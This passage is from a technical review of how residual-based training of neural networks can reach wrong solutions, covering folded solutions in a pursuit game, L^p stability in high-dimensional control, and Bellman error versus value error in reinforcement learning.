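At the start of training, the Fourier-feature network outputs a small, wavy function, so the residual $\partial_\tau V+0.2\|\nabla V\|-1$ is close to $-1$ almost everywhere. Steeper slopes in any direction bring it closer to zero. Gradient descent therefore steepens both rising and falling stretches, and dips in the initial wave can deepen into valleys. Snapshots of a shorter run on the circle show the network developing a zigzag in this way.

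Fourier features help a network overcome spectral bias, but they probably also create many of the initial dips. Jimenez and colleagues used eight frequencies throughout, so it is unknown whether fewer frequencies would have produced fewer folds.

They explain the folds' persistence by the cost of straightening them. To reverse a slope, the network has to pass through a slope of zero, which gives a residual of about $-1$ over a whole region. But there is another way to remove a fold, which is to lift the valley without changing the slopes on either side. For any $c\ge0$, the function

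$$\min\Big(V^*(\Delta,\tau),\ c+\frac{\operatorname{dist}(\Delta,\Delta_0)}{0.2}\Big)$$

satisfies the equation almost everywhere and meets the boundary conditions. As $c$ rises from 0 to 2.1 in the example above, the function changes continuously from the folded solution into the true one. No barrier in the loss blocks this route, but almost nothing pushes the network along it either. The only gain comes from the valley existing for a shorter part of the horizon, and that gain is proportional to the width of the rounded fold. The network can reduce the loss more directly by making the fold narrower.

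More training is therefore likely to sharpen the folds. The losses were still falling when the runs ended, and the curves showed no sign that the Fourier-feature networks were about to escape, though only longer runs could test this.

Some kinks cost nothing to round. Where the true ramp meets the plateau, a network can replace the minimum with a smooth version,

$$V_\mu=-\mu\log\Big(e^{-\tau/\mu}+e^{-(d-0.08)/(0.2\mu)}\Big).$$

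If $p$ is the weight of the first exponential in the sum, then $\partial_\tau V_\mu=p$ and $0.2\|\nabla V_\mu\|=1-p$. These add up to 1, so the residual away from the ridge is exactly zero for every $\mu>0$. The geometric network's largest errors, up to about 0.1, were at this corner and did not spread. At the bottom of a valley, both derivatives can be zero, so rounding the valley does produce a residual.

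### Why the wrong values are too low

In this game an almost-everywhere solution can lie below the true value function but never above it. To see why, start from any state and move $\Delta$ towards the capture set along the shortest path at speed 0.2, while $\tau$ runs down at rate 1. If $s$ is the time elapsed, then

$$\frac{dV}{ds}=-\partial_\tau V+\nabla V\cdot\dot\Delta\ \ge\ -\big(\partial_\tau V+0.2\|\nabla V\|\big)=-1.$$

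The value can therefore fall by at most one unit per unit of time. It must reach 0 when the path enters the capture set, after time $(d-0.08)/0.2$, or when the horizon runs out, after time $\tau$. Its starting value is at most the smaller of these two times, which is $V^*$. The equation might fail along this path, but it holds almost everywhere along almost every nearby path, so the bound extends to this path by continuity.

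The argument also applies to equations whose *Hamiltonian*, the part that depends on the slope, is convex. In *Convergence of the solutions of the discounted equation*, Davini, Fathi and colleagues (2014) state that a function with bounded slope that satisfies such an equation almost everywhere is a viscosity *subsolution*, meaning it meets the condition on test functions touching from above. They also prove a comparison principle for discounted equations, under which a subsolution never exceeds the true solution.

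The Hamiltonian is convex in this game because the pursuer is faster and only relative position matters. If the equation used the two players' positions separately, the evader's term would be concave, and the Hamiltonian would be neither convex nor concave. Many games cannot be reduced to relative position, and their false solutions may be too high in some places and too low in others.

### Lost boundary information in four dimensions

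The soft-periodic network's failures on the four-dimensional torus were different. Its values on the ramp were again too low, by 0.2 to 1.2 on average, but the main fault was that the ramp started too gently, with a slope of about 3 instead of 5 just outside the capture set.

The loss specifies the value inside the capture set, and the network has to learn the slope outside it from residuals at nearby points. Jimenez and colleagues calculated how many of the 2,048 points in a batch fall between distances of 0.08 and 0.12. There are about 84 on the circle, 13 on the two-dimensional torus and 0.1 on the four-dimensional torus, so most training steps on the four-dimensional torus include no points from this band.

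A larger batch would reduce the noise but would not give the band more weight. If the value in the band does not depend on $\tau$, a slope of 3 gives a residual of $0.2\times3-1=-0.4$. In four dimensions this error adds about 9 millionths to the mean squared residual, compared with a final loss of 71 millionths. On the circle the same error would add about 6,600 millionths, over 400 times the final loss there.

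Jimenez and colleagues attribute the low values over the whole ramp to this shallow initial slope, because the equation carries values outwards from the capture set. The band explains only part of the deficit, since it is 0.04 wide and a slope that is too low by 2 lowers the value by 0.08. The slope must also have been too low further out, which is plausible because even the region within 0.24 of the pursuer receives only about two points per batch.

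The periodicity penalty's samples also become sparser in higher dimensions. It uses 512 pairs of points per step, which gives 64 per unit of length on the faces of the two-dimensional torus and 8 per unit of volume on the faces of the four-dimensional one. The geometric and min-of-charts networks had the same sparse samples, but their inputs included the distance, so they could learn the ramp's slope from points anywhere on it. Their slopes near the capture set stayed close to 5.

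### Networks that chose the wrong image

The min-of-charts network takes a minimum over smooth functions, which can create peaks but not valleys. This rules out folds where two charts meet, though one chart could still contain a fold. The smallest output should come from the pursuer's nearest image, and it did in 26 runs. The network failed in the other four because the smallest output came from an image on the far side of the torus.

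The coordinates measured from a far image jump from $-2$ to $2$ where one coordinate of $\Delta$ crosses zero. The true value function is usually smooth there, so the network had to learn to cancel the jump. On the circle, the jump was harmless because it happens at a single point inside the capture set, where the loss fixes the value. On the two-dimensional torus, it happens along a line, 92% of which lies outside the capture set. The two affected runs there had value errors about three to four times those of the others, but every state was still within 5%. The run on the four-dimensional torus did worse, with an error of 0.099 and 93% of states within 5%.

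Jimenez and colleagues suggest giving the network only inputs that do not jump, namely the squared coordinates and the distance, but they did not retrain it with those inputs.

### The semiconcavity test

A folded solution has valleys that the true value function lacks, so a test of upward curvature can detect it. For a position $\Delta$, a direction $u$ of length 1 and a step $h$, compute the second difference

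$$S_h(\Delta;u)=\frac{V(\Delta+hu,\tau)-2V(\Delta,\tau)+V(\Delta-hu,\tau)}{h^2}.$$

The true ramp is a cone, which is straight in the outward direction and curves only sideways, with curvature $5/d$. The plateau is flat and the kinks are peaks, so for steps that do not reach the capture set

$$S_h(\Delta;u)\le\frac{5}{d-h}.$$

The second difference at the bottom of a valley between slopes of $-5$ and $5$ is $10/h$, or 500 when $h=0.02$. This is 50 times the curvature limit $5/d$, which is 10 at a distance of $d=0.5$.

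Jimenez and colleagues applied the test at 40,000 random positions with $\tau=4$, using eight random directions on the tori and one on the circle. They left out positions close to the capture set or next to a peak. The test needs 17 network evaluations per position on the tori and no derivatives. They scored each run by its largest ratio of second difference to $5/d$:

| Runs | Largest ratio |
|---|---:|
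| Fourier-feature, all 30 | 88–883 |
| Min-of-charts, the 3 harmful failures | 20.7–33.1 |
| Soft-periodic on the 4D torus, all 10 | 4.5–73 |
| All correct runs | 0.4–8.4 |

A threshold of about 10 separates the correct runs from the folded ones and from the three harmful min-of-charts failures. Jimenez and colleagues chose it after seeing these results, so its performance on a new problem is unknown. The share of positions with excessive curvature would have separated the runs less well, because it reached 4.1% in one correct run but only 1.0% to 1.3% in the min-of-charts failures on the two-dimensional torus.

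The test missed the two most accurate of the ten soft-periodic failures in four dimensions. Their ramps were too gentle but had no sharp valley. Checking the slope near the capture set reveals these failures without the closed form, because the equation requires a slope of 5 where the value does not depend on $\tau$.

Random probing can also miss a very small fold or one within about $h$ of a genuine peak. In high dimensions, a random direction tends to run partly along a fold instead of across it, so the test needs more directions as the dimension grows. Still, probing complements the residual well, because a wide fold raises the loss and a narrow one produces a large second difference.

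As in the exit problem, the theory behind the test relies on convexity. *Semi-concave singularities and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation* (2014) proves that, even without convexity, a semiconcave function that solves the equation almost everywhere meets the viscosity condition on functions touching it from below. It may still violate the condition on functions touching it from above. Without convexity, then, a false solution could pass the test and a true value function could fail it.

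Jimenez and colleagues propose adding the test to the training loss as a penalty on excessive second differences. This could make the residual informative again by limiting how sharp a fold can be. The largest curvature allowed outside the capture set is $5/0.08=62.5$. Under that limit, a valley between slopes of $-5$ and $5$ must be at least 0.16 wide. On the circle, one such valley lasting the whole horizon would add about 27,000 millionths to the mean squared residual, compared with 150 for the Fourier-feature network's final loss.

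A curvature limit can also be built into the network. A network of the form $\tfrac12C\|x\|^2-g(x)$, where $g$ is convex by construction, cannot curve upwards by more than $C$. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, compared the mirror image of this design, which limits downward curvature, with a penalty on ordinary networks. The built-in limit held everywhere, while the penalty could greatly reduce violations at the sampled points and sometimes gave a lower error, but its weight needed tuning. These experiments fitted known functions, so they do not show whether either approach would prevent folds when a network trains on a residual.

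### What a designer without the closed form would have seen

A designer who trained only the Fourier-feature network would have had little reason for concern. Its loss on independent points was small and still falling, and the median slope near the capture set was 5.00, the correct value, on both the circle and the two-dimensional torus.

No fixed loss threshold would have separated the folded solutions from the correct ones. The folded solutions on the four-dimensional torus had a median loss of 43 millionths, slightly less than the 48 millionths of the correct soft-periodic networks on the two-dimensional torus. Geometric and min-of-charts networks had losses 70 to 180 times lower on the same domain, so training one for comparison would have raised suspicion. In two dimensions, a map of the residual would also have shown a regular lattice of lines along the folds.

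Comparing seeds would have been an easier check. On the circle, the Fourier-feature networks' value errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.86. The networks with the smallest and largest errors must therefore differ by at least 0.93 in root-mean-square terms, so the designer would have seen that at least one was badly wrong. Exact folded solutions are never too high in this game, so taking the largest value over all seeds at each state could only improve on them. Jimenez and colleagues did not try this, and the guarantee may not hold for trained networks, which satisfy the equation only approximately. Agreement between seeds would be weak evidence of correctness, since Kim and colleagues' nine networks on a line all converged to the same false function.

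The geometric network's perfect record may not carry over to other problems, because the network received as an input the distance, which is the only function of position that $V^*$ depends on. In many control problems nobody knows such a quantity in advance. Changing the loss, for instance to the monotone finite differences that Bokanowski and colleagues use, does not require knowing it, but nobody has tested that on this game. The curvature limit in the semiconcavity test also came from the known form of $V^*$, and in other problems it would have to come from theory.

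Training and error measurements also excluded a strip of width 0.02 beside each face of the domain, so the results do not show how accurate any of the networks were at the ridge.

Adaptive sampling is another untested remedy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on a line, refinement guided by the ordinary residual could not find the false corner, but their network had an exact corner built in. The folds here are rounded, and the residual is well above that of the surrounding area, so adaptive sampling should be able to find them. Training on the extra points might remove the folds or only narrow them.

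## Control in 100 and 250 dimensions: when the mean squared residual is too weak

The folded solutions of the exit problem and the pursuit game occur only when there is no noise. With noise in every direction, the equation's second-derivative term gives a sharp valley a very large residual, and the true value function is usually smooth. But the mean squared residual has a different weakness as the number of state variables grows. *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is the wrong loss for high-dimensional control, because it can be arbitrarily small while the value error is arbitrarily large.

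### Norms and stability

The $L^p$ norm of a residual is

$$\|R\|_p=\Big(\int |R(x,t)|^p\,dx\,dt\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The usual loss estimates the square of the residual's $L^2$ norm. The $L^p$ norm gives more weight to large residuals as $p$ grows, and it approaches the $L^\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute residual. Suppose the domain has volume 1 and the residual is 10 on a ten-thousandth of it and zero elsewhere. The residual's $L^2$ norm is only 0.1, but its $L^8$ norm is 3.2, its $L^{16}$ norm is 5.6 and its $L^\infty$ norm is 10.

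Wang and colleagues study problems in which an agent chooses its velocity in $n$ dimensions, pays a cost that is a sum of powers of the velocity components, and faces equal noise in every direction. Such an equation is stable for the exponents $p$ and $q$ if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\text{error in } V \text{ and } \nabla V\;\le\; C\,\big(\|R[V]\|_p+\|V(\cdot,T)-g\|_q\big)$$

on any bounded region, once the right-hand side is small enough.

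The first theorem covers costs that grow at least as fast as the square of the speed. If $\alpha$ is the smallest power in the cost, stability holds when $p\ge\max\{2,\,n/\alpha\}$ and $q$ is large enough. For a quadratic cost in 100 dimensions, this means $p\ge50$. The requirement on the final values is much stricter, since $q$ must be above $n^2/2$, or 5,000. A second version of the theorem, which also compares the slopes of the final values, lowers the bound on $q$ to about 96.

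The second theorem shows that small exponents are not enough. For one equation with a quadratic cost, and for any $p$ between 1 and $n/4$, any $\varepsilon>0$ and any $A>0$, there is a smooth function $V$ with exactly the right final values such that

$$\|R[V]\|_p<\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|V-V^*\|_r>A,$$

whichever $r\ge1$ is used to measure the value error. The theorem covers the mean squared residual from eight dimensions upwards.

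### Why local violations are cheap

The published proof of the second theorem applies a lemma to exponents above $n$, where the lemma fails. The conclusion still holds, and a different argument makes the reason easier to see.

A function with residual $R$ is the exact value function of an otherwise identical problem whose running cost is lower by $R(x,t)$. A positive residual in a small region therefore acts like a spurious reward for being there. Suppose the residual is $K/a^2$ inside a ball of radius $a$ and zero outside. To stay in the ball, the agent has to steer against the noise, at a running cost proportional to $1/a^2$. If $K$ is large enough, the reward exceeds this cost, and the net gain per unit of time is also proportional to $1/a^2$. As the ball shrinks, this gain grows without limit, so travelling to the ball becomes worthwhile from anywhere nearby. The values are then far too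 low throughout the surrounding region as well as inside the ball.

The volume of the ball is proportional to $a^n$, so the $L^p$ norm of this residual is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a^2}\,(a^n)^{1/p}=a^{\,n/p-2}.$$

This goes to zero as the ball shrinks whenever $p<n/2$, which is exactly where the first theorem's guarantee for quadratic costs ends. The mean squared residual would expose the violation in two or three dimensions, where the $L^2$ norm grows as the ball shrinks, but not in five or more, where the norm goes to zero.

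In 100 dimensions the ball does not have to be small, because a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only $2.4\times10^{-40}$. If the noise term is $\Delta V$ and the control cost is a quarter of the squared speed, staying inside this ball has a control cost of about 3,100 per unit of time. A residual of 10,000 in the ball for one unit of time would push the value at its centre below $-6{,}800$, but the $L^2$ norm of the residual would be only about $1.5\times10^{-16}$.

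A large error can't go undetected in this way if the largest residual is small. A residual of at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude acts like a spurious reward or cost of at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of time, which changes the total over a horizon $T$ by at most $\varepsilon T$. The bound for the shifted residual therefore also holds here for the ordinary residual, in any number of dimensions.

### An experiment with a known answer

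Wang and colleagues tested their argument on a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, which has linear dynamics, a quadratic control cost and Gaussian noise:

$$\partial_tV+\Delta V-\|\nabla V\|^2=0,\qquad V(x,1)=\ln\frac{1+\|x\|^2}{2}.$$

The substitution $\psi=e^{-V}$ turns this into the ordinary heat equation, which gives the exact solution as an average over a standard normal vector $Y$:

$$V^*(x,t)=-\ln\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\Big(-V\big(x-\sqrt{2(1-t)}\,Y,\;1\big)\Big)\right].$$

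*Adversarial training* approximates the $L^\infty$ loss. Each training step starts with a search that takes random points and moves them 20 times, each time by a small amount in the direction that increases the squared residual. The network then trains on the resulting points. The same search runs on the final-time points. All networks had four layers of 4,096 units and trained for 5,000 steps in 100 dimensions or 10,000 steps in 250.

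The table gives the relative errors. The second figure for each dimension adds the errors in all the partial derivatives to the error in the value.

| Method | Value, $n=100$ | Value and gradient, $n=100$ | Value, $n=250$ | Value and gradient, $n=250$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PINN | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Adaptive time sampling | 3.05% | 13.63% | 7.18% | 18.38% |
| Learning rate annealing | 11.09% | 33.61% | 6.94% | 18.47% |
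| Curriculum | 3.40% | 9.53% | 6.72% | 17.52% |
| Adversarial training | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

The three other methods keep the mean squared residual, and none improves much on the ordinary PINN. Adversarial training cuts the value error by a factor of 13 in 100 dimensions and 7 in 250.

The combined figures understate the errors in the gradient, which determines the control. In 100 dimensions, the exact solution's values are about four times as large as the sum of its partial derivatives, so they dominate the denominator. Correcting for this, the gradient alone was off by roughly 45% for the ordinary PINN and 10% for the adversarial one. Plots of a two-dimensional slice at the initial time agree with this. The true slope there is at most about 0.014, and the ordinary PINN's error was close to 0.01 in some places.

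A low value error is also easy to achieve. The test points were drawn uniformly from the unit cube, where $\|x\|^2$ hardly varies in high dimensions, so the true value at these points depends almost entirely on time. A function of time alone could have an error of about 0.6% in 100 dimensions and 0.3% in 250, where the adversarial network's error is higher.

Minimising an $L^p$ loss directly is another way to use a large exponent, but in 100 dimensions only $L^4$ helped. It gave a value error of 2.42%, slightly better than the ordinary loss, while $L^8$ gave 54% and $L^{16}$ gave 113%. Wang and colleagues attribute the large errors to optimisation. In an $L^{16}$ loss, a point with twice the residual of another counts 65,536 times as much, so a few points in each batch determine the update and the estimate is extremely noisy. These runs don't test the first theorem, because all the exponents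 are below 25, where the second theorem still rules out a guarantee.

Adversarial training needs tuning too. With 20 search steps, raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the error from 0.27% to 8.8%, which is worse than ordinary training. Using the search for only one of the two loss terms gave an error of 2.79%.

### Does the theorem explain the errors?

The second theorem proves that a function with a small residual can have a value error of any size, but the experiment doesn't show that training produces such functions. The ordinary PINN's value errors were a few percent, on a problem whose true solution is smooth.

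The ordinary network's residual was not especially small either. Its loss fell from 0.098 after 1,000 steps to 0.041 after 5,000, while its value error fell from 6.18% to 3.47%. A loss of 0.041 allows a root-mean-square residual of up to 0.2, and the true solution's time derivative averages about 1.1 in size at the training points, so incomplete training could explain much of the error. Wang and colleagues instead take the falling loss as a sign that optimisation succeeded and that instability caused the remaining error. Evidence of a violation concentrated in a small region would have supported this more convincingly, but they do not report the ordinary network's largest residual.

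The sampling provides another explanation. Training points came from a standard normal distribution, so in 100 dimensions their $\|x\|^2$ is close to 100, while at the test points it is close to 33. Fewer than one training point in a billion would lie that close to the origin, and the ordinary network was trained on only 500,000, so the test measured how well it extrapolated. The adversarial search can move every coordinate by up to 1, which is far enough to reach the test region. Some of its advantage may come from wider coverage rather than the change of norm. An ordinary PINN trained on points from the unit cube would have separated the two effects.

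Wang and colleagues also tried three equations in 100 dimensions whose solutions are linear functions. Adversarial training was again the most accurate, with errors between 0.15% and 0.61%, compared with 1.11% to 3.82% for the ordinary PINN. On one of the equations, the curriculum method reached an error of 0.37% with the mean squared residual, so a loss without a stability guarantee can still lead to a good solution.

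### Later work on the largest residual

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every search step differentiates the residual again. *Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) reduces this work by sampling some of the equation's terms at each step instead of computing all of them. In 250 dimensions, this brought the error below 1% in 3.5 hours, compared with a day for the original method. Sampling also made adversarial training possible in 10,000 and 100,000 dimensions, with errors of about 5%.

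Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation takes less computation. *Solving Hamiltonian Constraint Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this for an equation from general relativity. Its loss includes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the residuals, which approaches the largest residual as a parameter $\beta$ increases. However, this term covers only the sampled points, whereas an adversarial search can move to points with larger residuals.

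Golpashin and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to the viscosity conditions. They prove that the largest violation of these conditions is zero exactly when the function is a viscosity solution. But they train on a penalty averaged over sampled points and test functions, so a small penalty does not bound the largest violation.

An adversarial search can also check a finished network, since it does not need the true values. A large residual would be a clear warning, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence, because the search follows the slope of the residual and could miss an isolated spike, as random sampling almost certainly would in 100 dimensions.

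### When a small residual is enough

Many equations are stable in the $L^2$ norm. De Ryck and Mishra show that a linear equation has this property if its inverse is bounded, meaning that a small change in the equation's source term produces only a small change in the solution. They also review explicit bounds for several nonlinear equations. One is the heat equation with a reaction term, $\partial_\tau V=\Delta V+f(V)$, where the slope of $f$ is at most $C$. Let $w$ be the value error and suppose the boundary values are exact. Multiplying the equation for $w$ by $w$ and integrating over space gives

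$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\int w^2\,dx\;\le\;(1+2C)\int w^2\,dx+\int R^2\,dx.$$

The squared error over a horizon $T$ is therefore at most $Te^{(1+2C)T}$ times the sum of the squared initial error and the squared residual. The number of dimensions does not appear in this factor.

The calculation fails for the control equation because its nonlinear term contains the gradient. The difference between $\|\nabla V\|^2$ and $\|\nabla V^*\|^2$ is $(\nabla V+\nabla V^*)\cdot\nabla w$, so the bound depends on the network's slope, which nothing limits in advance. If both slopes stay below $G$ and the error vanishes far away, the same steps give a factor of $Te^{(1+2G^2)T}$. This bound does not cover the spurious reward in a shrinking ball, because its slopes grow as $1/a$. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, the true slope never exceeds 1. If the network's slope has the same limit, the factor is about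 20, so a sufficiently small mean squared residual would guarantee a small error. Limiting the slope is an alternative to changing the norm, at least when a limit is known from theory.

Noise is essential here because if its coefficient is $\epsilon$ instead of 1, the exponent becomes $(1+2G^2/\epsilon)T$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. De Ryck and Mishra describe a similar breakdown for fluid equations as the viscosity goes to zero.

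Fixing the grid spacing also limits how narrow a violation can be. Bokanowski and colleagues prove that for proper monotone schemes, the root-mean-square residual bounds the error in the grid values up to a constant that does not worsen with dimension. The convergence rate of gradient descent on those values depends on the local scheme, not on the number of grid points. Choosing the points is still difficult, and they note that uniform sampling becomes more wasteful as the dimension grows.

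Policy iteration avoids the nonlinearity altogether. It evaluates a fixed policy, improves the policy using the value gradient, and repeats. Each evaluation solves a linear equation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, analyse this for problems with discount rate $\lambda$ and noise in every direction, when the network trains on a bounded region without boundary values. At a point $x$, the error $w$ for a fixed policy satisfies

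$$|w(x)|\;\le\;\frac{\text{largest residual}}{\lambda}+2n\,e^{-\kappa\,\rho(x)}\times\text{largest }|w|,$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the distance to the edge of the region and $\kappa$ depends on the dynamics and the dimension. The second term is the effect of the missing boundary values, which fades towards the interior. A related bound uses an $L^p$ norm with $p>n$ and also controls the gradient. In five dimensions, measurements agreed closely with it. Across 15 runs, the remaining gradient error was proportional to the $L^6$ norm of the residual on fresh points.

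Kim and colleagues also compared policy iteration with direct minimisation of the nonlinear residual, using the same network and number of steps on a linear-quadratic problem with a known solution. In two dimensions, the methods were equally accurate. In five, direct minimisation failed on one of three seeds. In ten, it failed on all three, with an average relative error of 880%, compared with 31% for policy iteration. Yet its residual on the nonlinear equation was only 1.2 to 1.7 times larger than policy iteration's.

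This is stronger evidence than the 100-dimensional experiment provides that training can reach a very wrong function with a comparatively small residual, even with noise in every direction. The networks may have approached another exact solution rather than formed a narrow spike, since the nonlinear equation can have other exact solutions without boundary values, like the false quadratic that Tassa and Erez found. Kim and colleagues do not identify the functions that their networks learned.

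Policy iteration also became less accurate in higher dimensions. With a fixed training budget, the $L^{n+1}$ norm of the residual rose from 0.0056 in two dimensions to 28 in fifty, and the value error rose from 0.6% to 43%. More training on a smaller region reduced the fifty-dimensional error to 4%. The guarantee holds in fifty dimensions, but it requires the residual to have a small $L^p$ norm with $p$ above 50, and that norm depends almost entirely on the few points where the residual is largest.

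## Reinforcement learning agents: Bellman error and value error

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. Values here are returns to be maximised, so the true value of every state is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A network that outputs 200 everywhere is wrong by 100, but its Bellman error is only

$$200-(1+0.99\times200)=1.$$

As before, a constant error shows up in the Bellman error multiplied by only $1-\gamma$.

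A uniform error like this raises every action's predicted value by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action the agent prefers. But it can mislead a designer who uses the predicted value to decide whether a policy is good enough to deploy. An error that differs between two actions can make the agent choose the worse one.

With discounting, the Bellman equation over all states has exactly one bounded solution, so the false kinks seen in the exit problem do not arise. The difficulties here are that a small residual can still allow a large value error, that data are incomplete, and that transitions are random.

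### Errors that cancel

For a fixed policy, let $\Delta(s)$ be the value error at state $s$ and $\epsilon(s)$ the Bellman error. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values from the one for the network gives

$$\epsilon(s)=\Delta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')].$$

Value errors at successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error if they have the same sign, and add up if they have opposite signs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network with a constant value error of 100 has a Bellman error of 1, while a network whose value error alternates between $1$ and $-1$ along a path has a Bellman error of magnitude 1.99. Ranking the two by Bellman error would therefore favor the network whose value error is 100 times larger.

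Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues use this relation in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* to prove that the largest value error is between $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error. At $\gamma=0.99$ the range is from about 0.5 to 100, and both ends are attainable. They also show that the value error at a state equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors encountered by following the policy from that state. If the Bellman error is 0.1 at every state along one route and $-0.1$ at every state along another, the first route's value is overestimated by 10 and the second's is underestimated by 10. The agent would take the first route even if its true value were 19 lower than the second's.

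To see how large the ratio gets in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of a fixed policy on five simulated robot tasks. The simulator and the policy were deterministic, so they could measure the Bellman error exactly. In one experiment, the training data were a single complete run of 1,000 steps, with no relevant transition missing. The table compares residual minimisation with regression on observed returns, using average absolute errors:

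| Task | Bellman error, residual | Value error, residual | Bellman error, returns | Value error, returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 | 23.39 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 5.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 | 8.87 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 | 16.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 | 4.50 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Residual minimisation left value errors 38 to 77 times as large as the Bellman errors. On the first three tasks, it had a lower Bellman error than regression on returns but a much higher value error. The comparison somewhat favours regression on returns, because the observed return in a deterministic problem is the true value, so that network was trained on true values.

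### States missing from the data

Incomplete data cause a worse problem, since even a Bellman error of exactly zero on the data then doesn't guarantee accurate values. A simple example has three states, A, B and C, with $\gamma=0.9$. From A, the agent can go left to B or right to C, and neither move earns a reward. Leaving C ends the episode with a reward of 10. Leaving B ends the episode with no reward, but the data contain no transition out of B.

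The correct value of going right is $0.9\times10=9$, and the data determine it. The correct value of going left is 0, but the only constraint on it is

$$Q(A,\text{left})=0.9\,V(B).$$

Setting $V(B)=k$ and $Q(A,\text{left})=0.9k$ gives zero residual for any number $k$. With $k=20$, going left appears to be worth 18, so the agent goes left and earns nothing. More transitions of the same kinds would not help, because their residuals would also be zero.

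Residual minimisation can even make a correct value wrong. Suppose each value is a separate number, and training starts with the correct $Q(A,\text{left})=0$ and an arbitrary $V(B)=20$. Gradient descent moves both numbers until they are consistent, at $V(B)=11.0$ and $Q(A,\text{left})=9.9$. Going left now looks better than going right. Bootstrapping would do no better in this example, since it would leave $V(B)$ at 20 and raise $Q(A,\text{left})$ to 18. Bootstrapping has an advantage only when a network generalises from other states and so starts with a reasonable guess for B, because it leaves that guess alone while residual minimisation distorts it.

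Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy can reach a state and action missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. Their example has two states, zero rewards and one recorded transition. The recorded state can have any value $C$ and still satisfy the equation if the unseen state has the value $C/\gamma$. The recorded state can also have the correct value but a large Bellman error, because the value of the unseen state is wrong.

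Their main benchmark shows how much this matters. They collected data with increasingly noisy versions of the policy they wanted to evaluate. At a noise level of 0.5, half of the actions were uniformly random and the rest had random noise added, so practically no recorded action matched the one the policy would choose. They compared residual minimisation with *fitted Q evaluation*, a form of bootstrapping that applies fitted Q iteration to a fixed policy. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a percentage of the average true value, at noise 0.5:

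| Task | Bellman error, residual | Value error, residual | Bellman error, fitted Q | Value error, fitted Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 63% | 170 | 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 43% | 35 | 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 | 56% | 343 | 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

Fitted Q evaluation had a lower value error than residual minimisation on all 25 noisy datasets, although its Bellman error was usually hundreds of times higher. Residual minimisation worked reasonably well on data from the policy itself, with value errors ranging from less than 1% to 16%.

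These errors come from separate test data collected by the same noisy policy. Fresh transitions therefore did not reveal the failure, although fresh collocation points probably would have done so for the convection equation. This is probably because the residual compares the value of a recorded action with the value of the policy's own next action, which the data never contain. The network can therefore learn consistently wrong values for the policy's actions and apply them to new transitions.

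Among networks trained by residual minimisation, the correlation between Bellman error and value error depended strongly on the source of the test data. It was 0.74 to 0.99 on data from the policy itself. On slightly noisy data it was between $-0.46$ and $-0.83$, so networks with lower Bellman errors tended to have larger value errors.

### Random transitions and double sampling

When transitions are random, the variance of the sampled targets biases residual minimisation, however much data there is. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, split the expected squared temporal-difference error into two parts:

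$$\text{squared sampled error}=\text{squared Bellman error}+\text{variance of }\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big).$$

The noise term in this loss depends on the network's own values at the next states, so the network can reduce it by making those values more alike, even if they should differ. Ordinary regression has a similar noise term, but it is the same for every candidate function.

A coin flip shows the effect. From a start state S, a fair coin sends the agent to state H or state T. H pays 10 and T pays 0, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the true values are 5 for S, 10 for H and 0 for T. The expected squared loss per episode is

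$$\tfrac12(V_S-V_H)^2+\tfrac12(V_S-V_T)^2+\tfrac12(V_H-10)^2+\tfrac12V_T^2.$$

The true values have a loss of 25, all of it from the coin. The minimum loss is 12.5, at $V_S=5$, $V_H=7.5$ and $V_T=2.5$. An agent in H that used these values would accept a certain reward of 8 to stop, although continuing gives 10.

In the 1990s Baird proposed *double sampling*, which draws two independent next states from the same state and multiplies the two sampled errors instead of squaring one. The random parts of the errors then average out, but the method needs a simulator that can return to the same state. For recorded data, Jiang and Xie describe a correction by Antos and colleagues that estimates the variance with a second function and subtracts it. That function must be flexible enough to represent the average target for every candidate value function. Bootstrapping has no such bias, because it treats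 the next state's value as fixed. In the coin example it learns 10 for H, 0 for T and then 5 for S. For language models, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) avoids double sampling by using a residual over the whole trajectory.

Double sampling cannot explain the robot results above, since everything in those experiments was deterministic.

### The residual as a guide to better policies

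A designer may care more about finding a good policy than about accurate values. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, tested whether reducing the residual leads to a good policy. They searched over policies and computed each policy's value exactly, so value errors could not affect the results. The residual at a state was then the amount the agent would gain by taking the best first action and following its current policy afterwards.

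They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best achievable return is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average residual}.$$

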